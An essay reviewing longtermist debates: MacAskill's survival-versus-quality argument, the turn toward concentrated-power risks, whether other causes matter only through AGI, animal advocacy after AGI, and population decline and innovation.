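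In MacAskill (2025), *Better Futures*, the main example sets S at 80% and F at 10%, which are close to his own views. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. In general the ratio is

S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F)

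With S at 95% and F at 5%, it rises to 361. With S at 99% and F at 1%, it reaches 9,801.

The crucial assumption is that F is low. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse defend it by arguing that excellent futures are a narrow target, easy to miss. People tend to picture utopia as a society like ours, but with plenty for everyone and no obvious injustices. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that such a society would fall far short of what is possible, perhaps because of one serious moral mistake that nobody noticed.

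Many people will find this hard to accept, because they would say that a society in which everyone had a long, free and happy life had achieved most of what matters. If F is 90% and S is 80%, the ratio falls to 0.44, and survival becomes the larger problem. So the dispute is partly about ethics, and no forecast about AGI could resolve it. The model is also poor at describing futures that are worse than nothing. If survival led on average to more misery than happiness, F would be negative and preventing extinction would do harm. MacAskill takes such futures seriously but mostly sets them aside to concentrate on making good futures better.

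Another reason he discounts survival comes from Philip Trammell. Survival work helps mainly in worlds that narrowly escape catastrophe. Those worlds are more likely than average to be badly organised, so they will probably have poorer futures than worlds that were never in danger. He also thinks that improving the quality of the future is more neglected, because nearly everyone already has selfish reasons to avoid a disaster.

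The ratio of 36 compares two complete solutions, and nobody can achieve either. Priorities depend on how much a given effort would improve the future's quality or reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the main example, closing a thousandth of the gap in quality is worth as much as removing 3.6% of the risk of catastrophe. If the second is easier, a longtermist should do it. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his position, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

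MacAskill also does not recommend aiming at a particular ideal society. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions carefully while many possible futures remain open. Hanson's review of MacAskill's earlier book raises a serious problem for plans of this kind. In the book, MacAskill accepts that we may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in later. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to stop nations competing while everyone reflects would also be strong enough to impose its own values. Such an institution could therefore close off the options it was created to protect.

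### The turn towards concentrated power

In May 2026 Michelle Hutchinson wrote that longtermists had moved their attention from human extinction towards risks such as extreme concentration of power. This puzzled her, because the old argument for focusing on extinction still seemed sound and she had seen little written about why longtermists should abandon it.

Hutchinson found several good reasons for a partial shift. Current AI models understand what people want much better than many researchers expected ten years ago, which makes an AI with totally alien goals less likely, and many more people now work on the problem. The pace of AI progress also favours people seeking power. If superintelligence had appeared within days, nobody would have had time to plan to seize it, and if it took many decades, governments could adapt. She also thought the US federal government had become less respectful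 of the separation of powers and unusually hostile to AI safety laws.

Hutchinson suspected that there were also less respectable causes. The struggle over OpenAI's board had made ambition within AI companies more vivid without necessarily revealing anything new. Many people who find extinction implausible also worry about concentrated power, so campaigners who want allies have an incentive to emphasise that risk. She admitted that she might be partly following the mood around her. She still thought it extremely hard to affect the distant future predictably, and gave risks other than extinction only somewhat higher priority than before.

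MacAskill replied that concern about AI takeover was never mainly about extinction. He thinks humanity has a better than even chance, perhaps 80% or more, of surviving past 2100 even if AI disempowers it. Sustaining present civilisation would take about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few AI systems with a slight preference for keeping people around would be enough. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, thought there were compelling arguments that disempowerment would most likely end in extinction. For a longtermist, though, AI would control the future in either case.

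MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He estimated a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation, though he said the figure would be lower for changes whose direction we can predict.

The value of influencing the future's quality depends heavily on how reliably we can judge which outcome is better. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an event that will raise or lower the value of the future by 10%. Someone who could control the outcome, but judged the better direction correctly only 60% of the time, would add about 1% to the future's expected value, as much as they would by eliminating a 1% risk of losing everything. If they judged correctly 90% of the time, they would add 4%. Longtermists who have turned from extinction to concentrated power have chosen one of the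 few questions about the future's quality on which that much confidence might be reasonable.

MacAskill also estimated that AI safety still receives ten to a hundred times as much money and labour from these communities as work on AI-enabled concentration of human power. In his survey at a February 2026 meeting, the 16 respondents ranked concentrated power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth, but he warned that such a small group was probably not representative.

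Some work could both help humanity survive and make a dictatorship less likely. Hutchinson mentions that protecting whistleblowers at AI companies could expose a dangerous model or a plot by executives. Another commenter points out that a dictator might hand so much authority to AI systems that an AI takeover would become easier. Someone deciding whether to work on defences against engineered pandemics faces a clearer trade-off, because those defences would do little to stop a dictator.

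## Do other causes matter only through their effect on AGI?

Defences against engineered pandemics could affect the AGI transition, because people have to be alive to go through it. Many longtermists would say that work on causes other than AGI matters in the long term only through effects like this. On this AGI-first view, an action has long-term value only by changing what happens before AGI arrives or how people develop and use AGI.

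Suppose AGI arrives in 2050 and the transition is over by 2060. A campaign to improve how a parliament makes decisions might prevent a war in 2045 or lead to a better AI law in 2052. Under the AGI-first view, both would count in the campaign's favor, but the wiser decisions the parliament might make in 2070 would not.

The view that other causes matter only through their effect on AGI doesn't follow from the definition of AGI, so anyone who holds it needs a reason to think AGI will differ from the Industrial Revolution. Countries, religions and political ideas survived that transition, and people who had campaigned for democracy or against slavery before it did good that lasted into the industrial age. They could have predicted that the effect would be good without foreseeing new technology such as the railways.

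### Unpredictable or unimportant?

People give two reasons for thinking that other causes matter only through their effect on AGI, and often conflate them. One is that nobody can predict how today's actions will affect the world after AGI, except through their effect on the transition. The other is that other effects wouldn't matter much even if we could predict them, because AGI would solve the problems these causes address anyway or make them trivial.

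A law that bans cages for hens might have no predictable benefits after AGI for either of two reasons. The first is that we can't tell whether the law would survive AGI, or whether it would still help hens if it did. The second is that we know nobody will farm hens after AGI, so we can predict that the law will have no effect by then. Better forecasting could solve only the first problem. To judge whether that problem applies, we need evidence about what has lasted through earlier upheavals and whether people at the time could tell that it would do good. The second depends on what the world after AGI will contain and who will make its decisions, so we need evidence about those too.

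Uncertainty alone doesn't reduce an action's expected value to zero. If a reform has a 5% chance of lasting and doing good, and a 1% chance of lasting and doing equally great harm, its expected value is 4% of what it would be if it were sure to last and do good. The value reaches zero only if good and harm are equally likely. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka and Ben West (2025) think an intervention could do harm about as easily as good in a transformed world, so they count its effects there only when someone can give a concrete reason to expect them.

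But unpredictability is also a problem for work on AGI. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines the objection that far-future effects are so hard to predict that the expected value of our actions depends mainly on their near-term effects. If that is right, a donor should probably buy malaria nets rather than fund AI research. The AGI-first view therefore has to claim that far-future effects are much easier to predict when they pass through AGI. Lock-in supports only part of this claim, because it explains how an effect could last but not which actions would make the outcome better.

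There may be a good chance that the technology for lock-in will arrive soon after AGI, but people who claim that later effects are unimportant often treat this as certain. Suppose there is an 80% chance that nothing done before AGI will last unless it shapes the transition. A project whose effects would last in the other 20% of cases keeps a fifth of its long-term value. That is a large reduction, but a project could make up for it by being cheap or neglected enough.

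### Why work on anything else?

The case for working directly on AGI starts from the claim that a superintelligent AI is unlikely to leave the future roughly as it would have been. It might have goals that lead it to kill everyone, or goals that differ from ours but happen to be harmless. If it shared our goals, it could give people far more of whatever they value. Ord also estimates that AI is about three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, the next largest risk on his list.

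Some people go further and argue that no danger other than AGI threatens literal extinction, because perhaps a thousand survivors would be enough to rebuild the population. They ask anyone who disagrees to describe, with probabilities, how a war or a pandemic could kill everybody. This request is reasonable for nuclear war but unfair for pandemics, since a detailed answer might help someone cause one. Researchers have good reason to keep their pandemic scenarios private, so the lack of a convincing public scenario is weak evidence that none exists.

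A disaster could also damage the long-term future without killing everyone. Suppose civilisation has a 5% chance of collapsing before AGI and, if it collapses, a 10% chance of never recovering. The existential risk from permanent collapse is then 0.5%, a twentieth of Ord's figure for AI. But survivors who did recover would still have to build AGI, perhaps in poorer and more hostile countries. If this raised the risk from AI from 10% to 20%, collapse would add another 0.45 percentage points of existential risk. Nearly half the long-term harm from collapse would then come from changes in who builds AGI and how.

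On these invented figures, AI is still about ten times as dangerous as collapse. But a career's value depends on how much risk the person can remove, so the figures don't mean everyone should work on AI. An arms control negotiator with 20 years of experience may be able to reduce the danger of nuclear war far more than the danger from AI.

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* raises a different doubt about focusing only on AGI, which it describes as an implicit bet on something like a silent intelligence explosion, in which AI changes little else in the world until developers have extremely advanced agents. If progress is slower, other technologies made possible by AI may transform the world first, and people will then build AGI under conditions that today's plans don't account for. Someone could still justify the bet by arguing that AGI will come very fast, or that people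 are especially well placed to help if it comes silently. But someone else could doubt both of these claims about the path to AGI and still agree that AGI will matter most in the end.

### Four indirect routes

If other causes matter through their effect on AGI, their supporters should be able to explain how. Greaves and Tarsney discuss many indirect ways to reduce existential risk, but they usually mean existential risk in general rather than AGI specifically.

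**Nuclear war.** They think that making war between great powers less likely would notably reduce existential risk from nuclear weapons. People could try to calm regional conflicts that might spread, or protect democracy in the great powers, since political scientists have found that democracies are less likely to fight each other. That finding is evidence about war, but the link from war to AGI rests mostly on plausible reasoning: a government that expects to be attacked has more reason to rush its AI projects and hide them from its rivals. A war could also make AGI either safer or more dangerous. If it destroyed the factories that make advanced chips, it would delay AGI, which might give safety researchers more time or might leave AGI to a victor who cared less about safety.

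**Biosecurity.** More than half of countries have health systems that fall short of the International Health Regulations, the agreed minimum standards for detecting and responding to outbreaks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that bringing every country up to these standards would save more expected lives per dollar than malaria nets, on most estimates of the danger, even counting only the reduced risk of extinction. Greaves and Tarsney find this argument convincing. The result depends on other dangers ending too, as Thorstad's objection showed, but not on any effect on AGI. Surviving until AGI arrives already matters on the AGI-first view, so that view gives no reason to exclude this work.

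The transition could make biosecurity more urgent as well. If AI gives many more people the ability to design pathogens, the years around AGI may be the most dangerous. A clinic can notice a strange fever whether a person or an AI system designed the disease. But the programme would have to be ready in time. If it takes five years to build and AGI arrives in ten, it protects people for only half the period before AGI.

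**Political institutions.** Better education could lead voters to demand sensible policies, and it could train some of the officials who will carry them out. With better forecasting, governments could predict when AGI is likely to arrive, who will probably build it and how quickly its abilities will grow. These effects on the AGI transition are direct, but there is little evidence about how large they are. Greaves and Tarsney point out that huge numbers of talented people have tried to improve values and institutions for thousands of years, often in opposite directions, so one more campaigner may change very little. They consider long-term forecasting much more neglected.

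The AGI-first view suggests being selective about which institutions to improve. A reformer who knew in 1750 that the Industrial Revolution would begin in Britain would have had good reason to concentrate on Britain. Today, the equivalent might be the few governments and companies likely to lead in AI. Karnofsky argues in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* that it matters enormously who leads, because automating research first could put one country centuries ahead. He also warns that people tend to be too confident about which side is the good one. Improving oversight inside a leading country is therefore safer than helping that country win.

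**Growth in poor countries** has the weakest link to AGI of the four. Aschenbrenner's argument that growth shortens the time of perils concerns the world economy as a whole, and the poorest countries develop very little of the world's AI. It is also unclear whether faster growth would help overall, as Greaves and Tarsney conclude. They describe a case in which the danger from AGI depends on the values of the most powerful governments and companies when it arrives. If those values are improving, and growth makes AGI arrive sooner, then growth increases the danger.

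The economist Tyler Cowen gives another long-term reason to favour growth, which is that a richer world now would leave people better off at every later date. Greaves and Tarsney doubt this because welfare on Earth will probably level off. If growth lets people reach that level ten years early, they gain ten better years, no matter how long humanity survives afterwards. AGI would shorten the gain further by making welfare level off sooner. Growth in a poor country could still have a lasting effect if the wealth its people held at the transition determined their share of what came later, but nobody has shown that a few extra percentage points of growth would change that share much.

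Work on war, disease, bad government and poverty already receives a lot of money because it helps people alive today. This makes it harder for one more donor to achieve anything through these indirect routes. Greaves and Tarsney still think the longtermist case for some of this work is highly plausible, and they name foresight and health systems in poor countries as still underfunded.

### What would animal advocates leave behind?

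Animal advocacy is a good test of the AGI-first view because advocates often hope for lasting reforms but work on practices that AGI might end. In 2025 the charity Anima International asked for advice on how AGI should change such work. Lizka and Ben West spent about three days on a review. Their cautious answer was that advocates should count the good a project does before the world changes and value its later effects at roughly zero, unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last.

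One estimate of Anima's work in Poland assumed that companies' welfare commitments would remain relevant for a median of 37 years, but the median falls to nine under a schedule that allows for AI. Commitments that take effect slowly lose the most value. If there is a 10% chance each year that AI makes a reform irrelevant, a campaign that takes effect after five years keeps 59% of its value, while one that takes effect after a year keeps 90%. The slower campaign would have to do about one and a half times as much good to be worth choosing.

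Lewis Bollard, who directs grants for farm animal welfare, questioned the discount to zero in a comment on the review. He listed six ways the world might look in 2050 and asked whether McDonald's promise to buy cage-free eggs would still matter in each. It would not matter in three of them, where there were no physical humans left, people ate completely different food, or people no longer wanted McDonald's. It would still matter in the other three, where McDonald's survived a radical change, AGI turned out to be more like the internet, or AGI never came. He saw no reason to think the first three were much more likely than the others.

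West replied that he only meant nobody should assume a commitment will keep its value. Companies have treated a 40% rise in egg prices as enough reason to abandon such commitments, and the collapse of the existing economic order would give them a better excuse. He added that if McDonald's could run without human workers, somebody would probably also have found a more profitable way to produce eggs than battery cages, and it might be even crueller.

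Bollard is right that zero is too low for the next few decades, and West concedes this in the weaker claim. But a promise can still help hens in 2050 without being permanent. Their disagreement matters a great deal to a donor who wants to spare hens from cages, but very little to a longtermist, who needs the promise to change what happens over millions of years. A particular farming reform almost certainly won't do that.

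Laws might last longer than promises. Lizka and Ben West think parts of US law, including bad laws, are unusually likely to survive the transition. The US Department of Agriculture already has instructions to buy surplus farm products, which can keep animal farming profitable when nobody wants the meat. If AI systems enforced a rule like this, farms could continue after everyone had stopped eating animals. Preventing such a rule could be worth more than winning another reform, though Lizka and West don't know of any concrete opportunities to prevent one.

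Moral attitudes may be even more durable, because ethical views may change more slowly than technology, as Karnofsky suggests in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. A society that already protected animals might then keep doing so through a period of explosive progress, while one that cared little about them might become technologically advanced and still treat them badly. This is one of the clearest ways work unrelated to AI could affect the far future. Karnofsky is less hopeful about policies, because he doubts that anyone can design and pass measures today that will reliably make things better as the world changes radically.

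Advocates can also try to influence AI systems directly. According to *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, Compassion in Machine Learning creates artificial training data meant to make AI systems more sympathetic to animals, and Sentient Futures works on tests that measure this sympathy. The effect could persist if developers keep using similar methods or train new models on text that older ones wrote. But it could disappear if developers change their methods, or if customers complain that a model won't help with requests such as how to cook veal.

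Even a lasting change could do harm. If animal farming would otherwise end because it became unprofitable, an AI system with fixed ideas about how to keep hens might preserve it in an improved form. Lizka and Ben West therefore prefer teaching AI systems general moral principles rather than rules about particular animals. They also doubt that one system's values will matter much if many AI systems compete, just as farmers today can't avoid cruelty by caring more if their rivals would undercut them.

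Animal farming may be the wrong concern if AGI makes it obsolete. Tractors replaced oxen and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons, so some new technology will probably replace farmed animals too. *The future will be weirder than that* predicts this with more confidence. Most of the remaining animals would then be ones people keep out of affection or for the sake of nature. Lizka and Ben West therefore suggest that work aimed at the world after AGI should focus mainly on wild animals, whose suffering people might preserve, or even spread to other planets, because they love wilderness.

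### Fast results or a better transition?

If nobody can influence what happens to animals after AGI, advocates should look for quick and reliable results. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* gives the example of the Shrimp Welfare Project, which helps shrimp farmers adopt more humane methods of slaughter. It warns that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference, even though advocates think of them as fast.

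The post's author is least optimistic about this option. Turning to quick reforms makes advocates less likely to abolish factory farming before AGI arrives, and the author believes abolition would matter far more to the distant future than any suffering prevented in the next few years. This could be right if attitudes persist as Karnofsky suggests. But abolition would have to happen within perhaps a decade, and the change in attitudes would have to influence whoever controls AGI. An advocate who gives each a 10% chance gets only a 1% chance of both.

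*How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* recommends work that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as building relationships with AI companies and investing in infrastructure for alternative proteins. AGI could help producers expand quickly if it comes soon, and the infrastructure would still help replace factory farms if AGI comes late.

Another possibility is that ordinary AI safety work is the best way to help animals in the long run. In March 2026 the EA Forum held a week-long debate on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." If this is true, advocates who care about the far future have little reason to run separate campaigns. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?* argues that people in AI safety have thought more carefully than the animal welfare movement about how superintelligence would affect animals,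 though it also says that AI safety work focused on animals has some merit.

The claim that other causes matter only through their effect on AGI is much more convincing for farmed animals than for wild ones. People who controlled AGI could give up meat without losing anything once something better and cheaper existed. To help wild animals, they would have to decide to intervene in nature, and most people have never thought of wild animal suffering as a problem anyone should solve. An AGI that faithfully served their present values might do nothing about it.

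### Lives saved now

The AGI-first view is about long-term value, so it gives little reason not to save lives today. Suppose a malaria net saves a two-year-old in 2027 who would otherwise live to 67, and there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in 2040. The child gains 65 years if that doesn't happen and 13 if it does, for an expected gain of about 60 years, only 8% less than without the risk from AI. If AGI instead led to much longer lives, the child would gain more than 65 years.

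The benefit of a bed net is safe because most of it doesn't depend on any institution or technology that AGI might replace. A child saved by the net benefits from being alive, whatever happens to the clinic that handed it out. Programmes whose benefits depend on the job market 20 years later are less secure. Teaching a seven-year-old to read may not raise her earnings at 27 if AI does the work she trained for, although she would still be able to read.

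Someone who gives to global health to help people alive now has little reason to stop just because AGI is coming, though they have some reason to prefer treatments that work quickly. A strong longtermist would still say that AI work does far more good, but would have said the same about preventing pandemics or nuclear war before anyone expected AGI soon.

### How far does longtermism reach?

The AGI-first view is one answer to the broader question of how many actions longtermism should govern. Greaves and Tarsney distinguish minimal longtermism, which they think the usual arguments support, from an expansive form that many people adopt without noticing the difference.

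| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| What greatly improves the far future? | Perhaps only direct work on dangerous technologies | A great variety of actions with little in common |
| Whose decisions are affected? | Donors, people choosing careers and some policymakers | Nearly everyone, in nearly every decision |
| How much should society spend? | Perhaps less than 2% of world income | Possibly far more, since the far future would still matter most after half of world income had gone to it |

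The AGI-first view is minimal in that it singles out one technology, but it becomes expansive if its supporters count every indirect effect on AGI, because almost everything has some. Greaves and Tarsney call one version of this reasoning the "many levers" argument. Economic growth, education and norms of civility probably all make some difference to the far future, and nearly every choice affects at least one of them. For example, an expensive breakfast leaves someone with less to save, and a nutritious one makes them more productive at work. If the far future is large enough, these tiny effects could outweigh the pleasure of the meal.

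Greaves and Tarsney find this suggestive but inconclusive. It depends on how much is at stake, and nobody knows how quickly the effect of a breakfast choice weakens as it passes through growth to AGI. Also, if experts can't say whether growth makes AGI safer or more dangerous, a person choosing breakfast has no long-term reason to prefer either meal, however many lives are at stake.

Greaves and Tarsney's discussion of money is more practical. They suppose that the world spends 0.001% of its income, about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk, and that each doubling of that spending does the same amount of good. If an extra dollar spent this way now does ten times as much good as giving it to someone living on $500 a year, a tenfold increase in spending would remove that advantage. The best overall level of spending would be higher, at about 0.25% of world income. If the extra dollar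 does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%. If it does 1,000 times as much, which is between their two examples, the best level is 20%. Greaves and Tarsney think reasonable people can hold views across this whole range.

The AGI-first view therefore depends partly on how much is currently spent on AI safety. The first good safety researchers may do more good than anything else a longtermist could fund, but the ten-thousandth may not. Greaves and Tarsney imagine a society that has already paid for the best direct work, where the best remaining ways to reduce risk are competent government, a healthy economy and a well-educated public. They find this more plausible than a future in which most people work in safety laboratories and live on rice and beans, partly because people wouldn't tolerate that for long. As more money goes into AI safety, other causes should become more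 attractive even to someone who cares only about AGI.

### A longer list of AGI causes

Another response is to accept that AGI matters most but count more problems as part of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, argues that preparing for AGI means more than aligning AI systems, because an intelligence explosion would create many other challenges and people can't always leave them to later AI systems. Karnofsky's list in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* includes power imbalances and how people first use advanced AI. For instance, society may handle later systems better if early ones mainly help people learn the truth than if they mainly spread propaganda.

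This makes several familiar causes relevant again as work on AGI. An expert on treaties could work on agreements between countries to share the benefits of AGI, and a campaigner for better public debate could work on how AI systems present evidence. Their skills would carry over, but they would have to change what they do, because renaming an existing project would not increase its effect on AGI.

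A commenter on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* objected that the paper assumes people will be able to align or control superintelligence, which nobody has shown to be possible. Karnofsky agrees that the other issues on his list would seem irrelevant if misaligned AI defeated humanity. But this is a reason to discount those issues by the chance of that defeat, so a 10% chance would reduce their value by 10%, and a 90% chance by 90%. Anyone certain that nobody can control superintelligence should set aside both these issues and alignment research, and try to stop people from building it.

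## Do slow problems such as population decline and climate change still count as long-term?

Longtermists have argued about population decline in more detail than any other slow problem. The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that it is worth worrying about in the chapter *Depopulation and Longtermism* and, for general readers, in their 2025 book *After the Spike*. The book's title refers to a graph of births per year across human history, which stays almost flat for thousands of years, climbs steeply to a peak around 2014 and, if present childbearing habits last, falls steeply again.

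In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill drew rows of stick figures, each standing for ten billion lives. If ten billion people lived on Earth in every century for 500 million years, a complete drawing would need five million figures. Geruso and Spears calculate in *With a Whimper*, a 2023 draft chapter, that it would need only three if the whole world settled at the 2020 US fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and in that case fewer than 30 billion would follow.

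### How a small shortfall compounds

Mothers have about 105 boys for every 100 girls, so 100 women need about 205 children to replace themselves. If they have 166, about 81 are girls. At the same rate, those 81 have 66 daughters, who have 53, and by the tenth generation, after three centuries at 30 years a generation, there are 12. At East Asia's fertility of about 1.2 children per woman, the number falls to about 12 in four generations.

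The total number of future births is finite for the same reason. At 140 million births a year, one generation has about 4.2 billion babies. If each generation were 81% as large as the last, they would total 4.2 billion/(1 − 0.81), or about 22 billion. Geruso and Spears get a somewhat higher figure because they follow the United Nations projection until 2100 and only then let fertility settle at its final level.

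| Lasting fertility | Where it was normal in 2023 | Daughters per 100 women | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 88 | 2495 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 81 | 2345 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 73 | 2275 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 59 | 2240 | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 49 | 2235 | 2270 |

The arithmetic is certain, but fertility may not stay this low. Geruso and Spears cite a forecast by Raftery and Ševčíková of a 90% chance that world fertility will stay below replacement until 2300. They also count 27 countries with good records where women's average number of children over a lifetime has fallen below 1.9, and it has not risen above 2 again in any of them. That record is impressive, but it starts with women born in 1950, so it covers two or three generations, and the decline would take about ten. The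 27 countries have also been through many of the same social changes, so they give less evidence than 27 independent cases would.

Recent data suggest that the decline may start sooner than demographers thought. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% chance that world population will peak this century. Its central projection, as summarised by the research institute IISD, is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, argue that global fertility has probably already fallen below replacement, and that nothing in an economy pushes it back up. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that their figures put the peak at about nine billion around 2056.

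### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Geruso and Spears believe it is a loss in itself when people who could have lived are never born, but in their chapter they set this aside and consider how depopulation would affect everyone who comes later. They worry mainly that material progress would slow. A large economy lets people specialise, and a world with far fewer people would have far fewer molecular biologists to design a vaccine quickly. Ideas, unlike most goods, also aren't used up when people use them. Any number of builders can rely on Pythagoras's theorem to make a right angle. Each person with a useful idea can therefore benefit everyone else, and a smaller population has fewer such people.

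Economists had mostly overlooked what a shrinking population would mean for growth. Jones (2020) pointed out in *The End of Economic Growth?* that models in which new ideas drive growth typically assume a constant or growing population. Robin Hanson gives a simple version of the problem in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*. People try the easiest improvements first, which should slow progress, but a richer and more knowledgeable world can try more improvements. The two effects have roughly balanced, so growth has been fairly steady. If the economy shrank to a tenth of its peak, people would find at most a tenth as many innovations a year as they did at the peak.

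One of Hanson's readers objected that this describes slower innovation, not an end to it. Hanson answers that total innovation so far is proportional to all past economic activity. In an economy that shrinks exponentially, all future activity adds up to a finite amount, just as future births do, so innovation approaches a ceiling however long the decline lasts.

He estimates the ceiling in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. Suppose the economy used to double every D years and now halves every H years. Everything it will ever produce during the decline equals what it would have produced in T more years of growth, where

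T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every 23.9 years until it peaks, along with population, in 30 years. If it then halves every 60 years, which corresponds to a fertility of about 1.5 children per woman, the decline would bring only as much innovation as 43 years at the old rate. Including the 30 years before the peak, humanity could expect about 73 more years' worth of innovation, and then centuries of almost none. At a fertility of 1.66, the population would halve about every 99 years, and the total would be about 86 years' worth.

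A standard model of research gives a similar answer. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the technology level A grows at the rate αS^λA^(−β), where S is the number of researchers and the other letters are constants. The exponent −β means that progress gets harder as technology advances. To keep technology growing by 1.25% a year, the number of researchers has to grow by 4% a year. If it instead shrinks at a rate n for ever, starting when technology is growing at a rate g, the final level of technology follows from

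(A at the end/A at the start)^β = 1 + (β/λ) × (g/n)

The growth rates of 4% and 1.25% imply that β/λ is 3.2. A fertility rate of 1.66 makes n about 0.7% a year. If λ is 1, technology then rises by only about 81% over all future history, equal to 48 years of progress at today's rate.

Both calculations assume that research shrinks along with the population, but it doesn't have to. If one person in a hundred does research today, gradually raising that share to six in a hundred would keep the number of researchers constant for about 250 years at a fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) describes a model in which output can outpace a falling population if research and development is productive enough.

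The historical evidence is also less gloomy than the theory. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) summarises work by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues, who compared countries between 1950 and 2020. Countries with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 had about 26% higher output per worker in 2020. They also patented more labour-saving inventions, perhaps because workers were scarce. The researchers found no statistically significant link between birth rates and the total size of the economy, which matters for Hanson's argument because he uses population as a stand-in for the economy.

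But a country with few births could use ideas from a world whose population was growing fast. When the world's population is shrinking, no country has that outside source. The study is good evidence that ageing countries can prosper for several decades, but much weaker evidence about a global decline that lasts for centuries.

Even if progress stopped, the far future would not obviously be worse. In the version of Jones's model that Hanson describes, consumption per person levels off rather than collapsing. A commenter on Hanson's estimate suggested that innovation per year of human life is what matters, and that a smaller population with slower progress loses nothing by this measure. Someone who cares about the next million years might add that a 500-year pause would take up very little of that time.

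A long period of stagnation would still expose humanity to some dangers every century, however few people were alive. Ord's figures imply a risk of one in fifteen per century from dangers other than AGI. If that risk continued through a pause of five centuries, humanity would have a 29% chance of suffering an existential catastrophe before progress resumed. The figure is probably too high, since a poorer world with fewer people might also build fewer weapons. Even so, this risk is a much better longtermist reason to fear stagnation than the lost growth.

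### Too few to survive?

Geruso and Spears also worry that a small population would be easier to wipe out. Their example is an asteroid that will kill everyone unless somebody pays to deflect it. Deflecting it costs the same whether it saves ten billion people or ten million. If people are equally rich in both cases, a 0.1% tax on the larger population raises twice as much as a 50% tax on the smaller one.

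This danger is further away than slower progress. Ten million births a year would support about 800 million people, roughly the world's population in the middle of the eighteenth century. At a fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman, the population wouldn't fall to ten million until about 3070. At a rate of 1.2, it would reach that level around 2525.

Low fertility is unlikely to continue until humanity dies out, as Geruso and Spears accept. They fear that a population of some millions, or a few hundred million, would meet a disaster that a larger one could have survived. They also note that more people might create more threats, but they don't account for those threats. Engineered pathogens are the obvious example, and Ord estimates that they are far more dangerous than asteroids.

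### What AGI would change

With AGI, the supply of new ideas would no longer depend on births. In the research model above, S would include AI systems, which a company can copy as soon as it has the computers to run them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that technology could reach about 50 times its starting level within a decade of AI matching human research effort, which is more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. AI workers could also fill the jobs an ageing population leaves empty, and a small population with an enormous automated economy could easily afford to deflect an asteroid.

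AGI could also break the link between births and the number of future people. Most people who ever live might be digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. If a thousand of them doubled their numbers every year, there would be more than 30 billion in 25 years. Their eventual number would depend on energy, materials and the choices of whoever controlled them, and hardly at all on how many babies people had in 2100. Artificial wombs could help biological humans in a similar way, and so could longer lives. If nobody died of old age, the population would grow even at 1.2 births per woman.

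Geruso and Spears answer the reply that AI will fix depopulation by saying that nobody should be confident such technologies will arrive within the next 300 years. "But depopulation could win the race," they write. They are right that "AI will fix it" is itself a forecast, and it combines several claims. AGI has to arrive before the decline does its damage, and it has to replace human researchers as well as assist them. For the population to recover, someone must also want more people to exist. An artificial womb would spare people pregnancy but not the 18 years of raising a child, and rich people with AI servants might be content to let their society keep shrinking. If digital minds turn out not to be conscious, creating billions of them would not replace the missing lives.

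These claims aren't equally important to the far future. AGI could end the economic danger even if nobody ever wanted more children, and a small, safe population could grow again whenever its members decided to have more. A population of ten million that doubled every 25 years would pass ten billion in 250 years. The reply therefore depends mainly on whether AGI arrives in time.

### How much progress does AGI still need?

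The projected dates support the reply. The United Nations projects a population of 10.2 billion in 2100, about 1% below the peak. On the earlier projection, the population grows until about 2056. If the 90% forecast that Forethought cites for AGI by 2100 is roughly right, AGI will very probably come before the population has fallen far.

However, Hanson's argument implies that the distance to AGI should be measured in years' worth of innovation rather than calendar years. Suppose the world has only 73 more years' worth before the pause. If AGI needs 20, depopulation hardly delays it. If it needs 100, AGI won't arrive until population and the economy have recovered, which might take many centuries. Hanson thought that reaching human-level AI before the pause would be "quite a challenge", and warned that deliberately slowing AI down would make it harder.

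The deadline is also quite uncertain. If population peaks in 2085 instead of 2056 and fertility settles at 1.66, the same formula gives about 115 years' worth of innovation from now. Population decline is therefore a serious threat to AGI only if AGI is much harder to build than most people working on it expect. Someone who sees a 10% chance of that should still discount the long-term harm of depopulation by about 90%.

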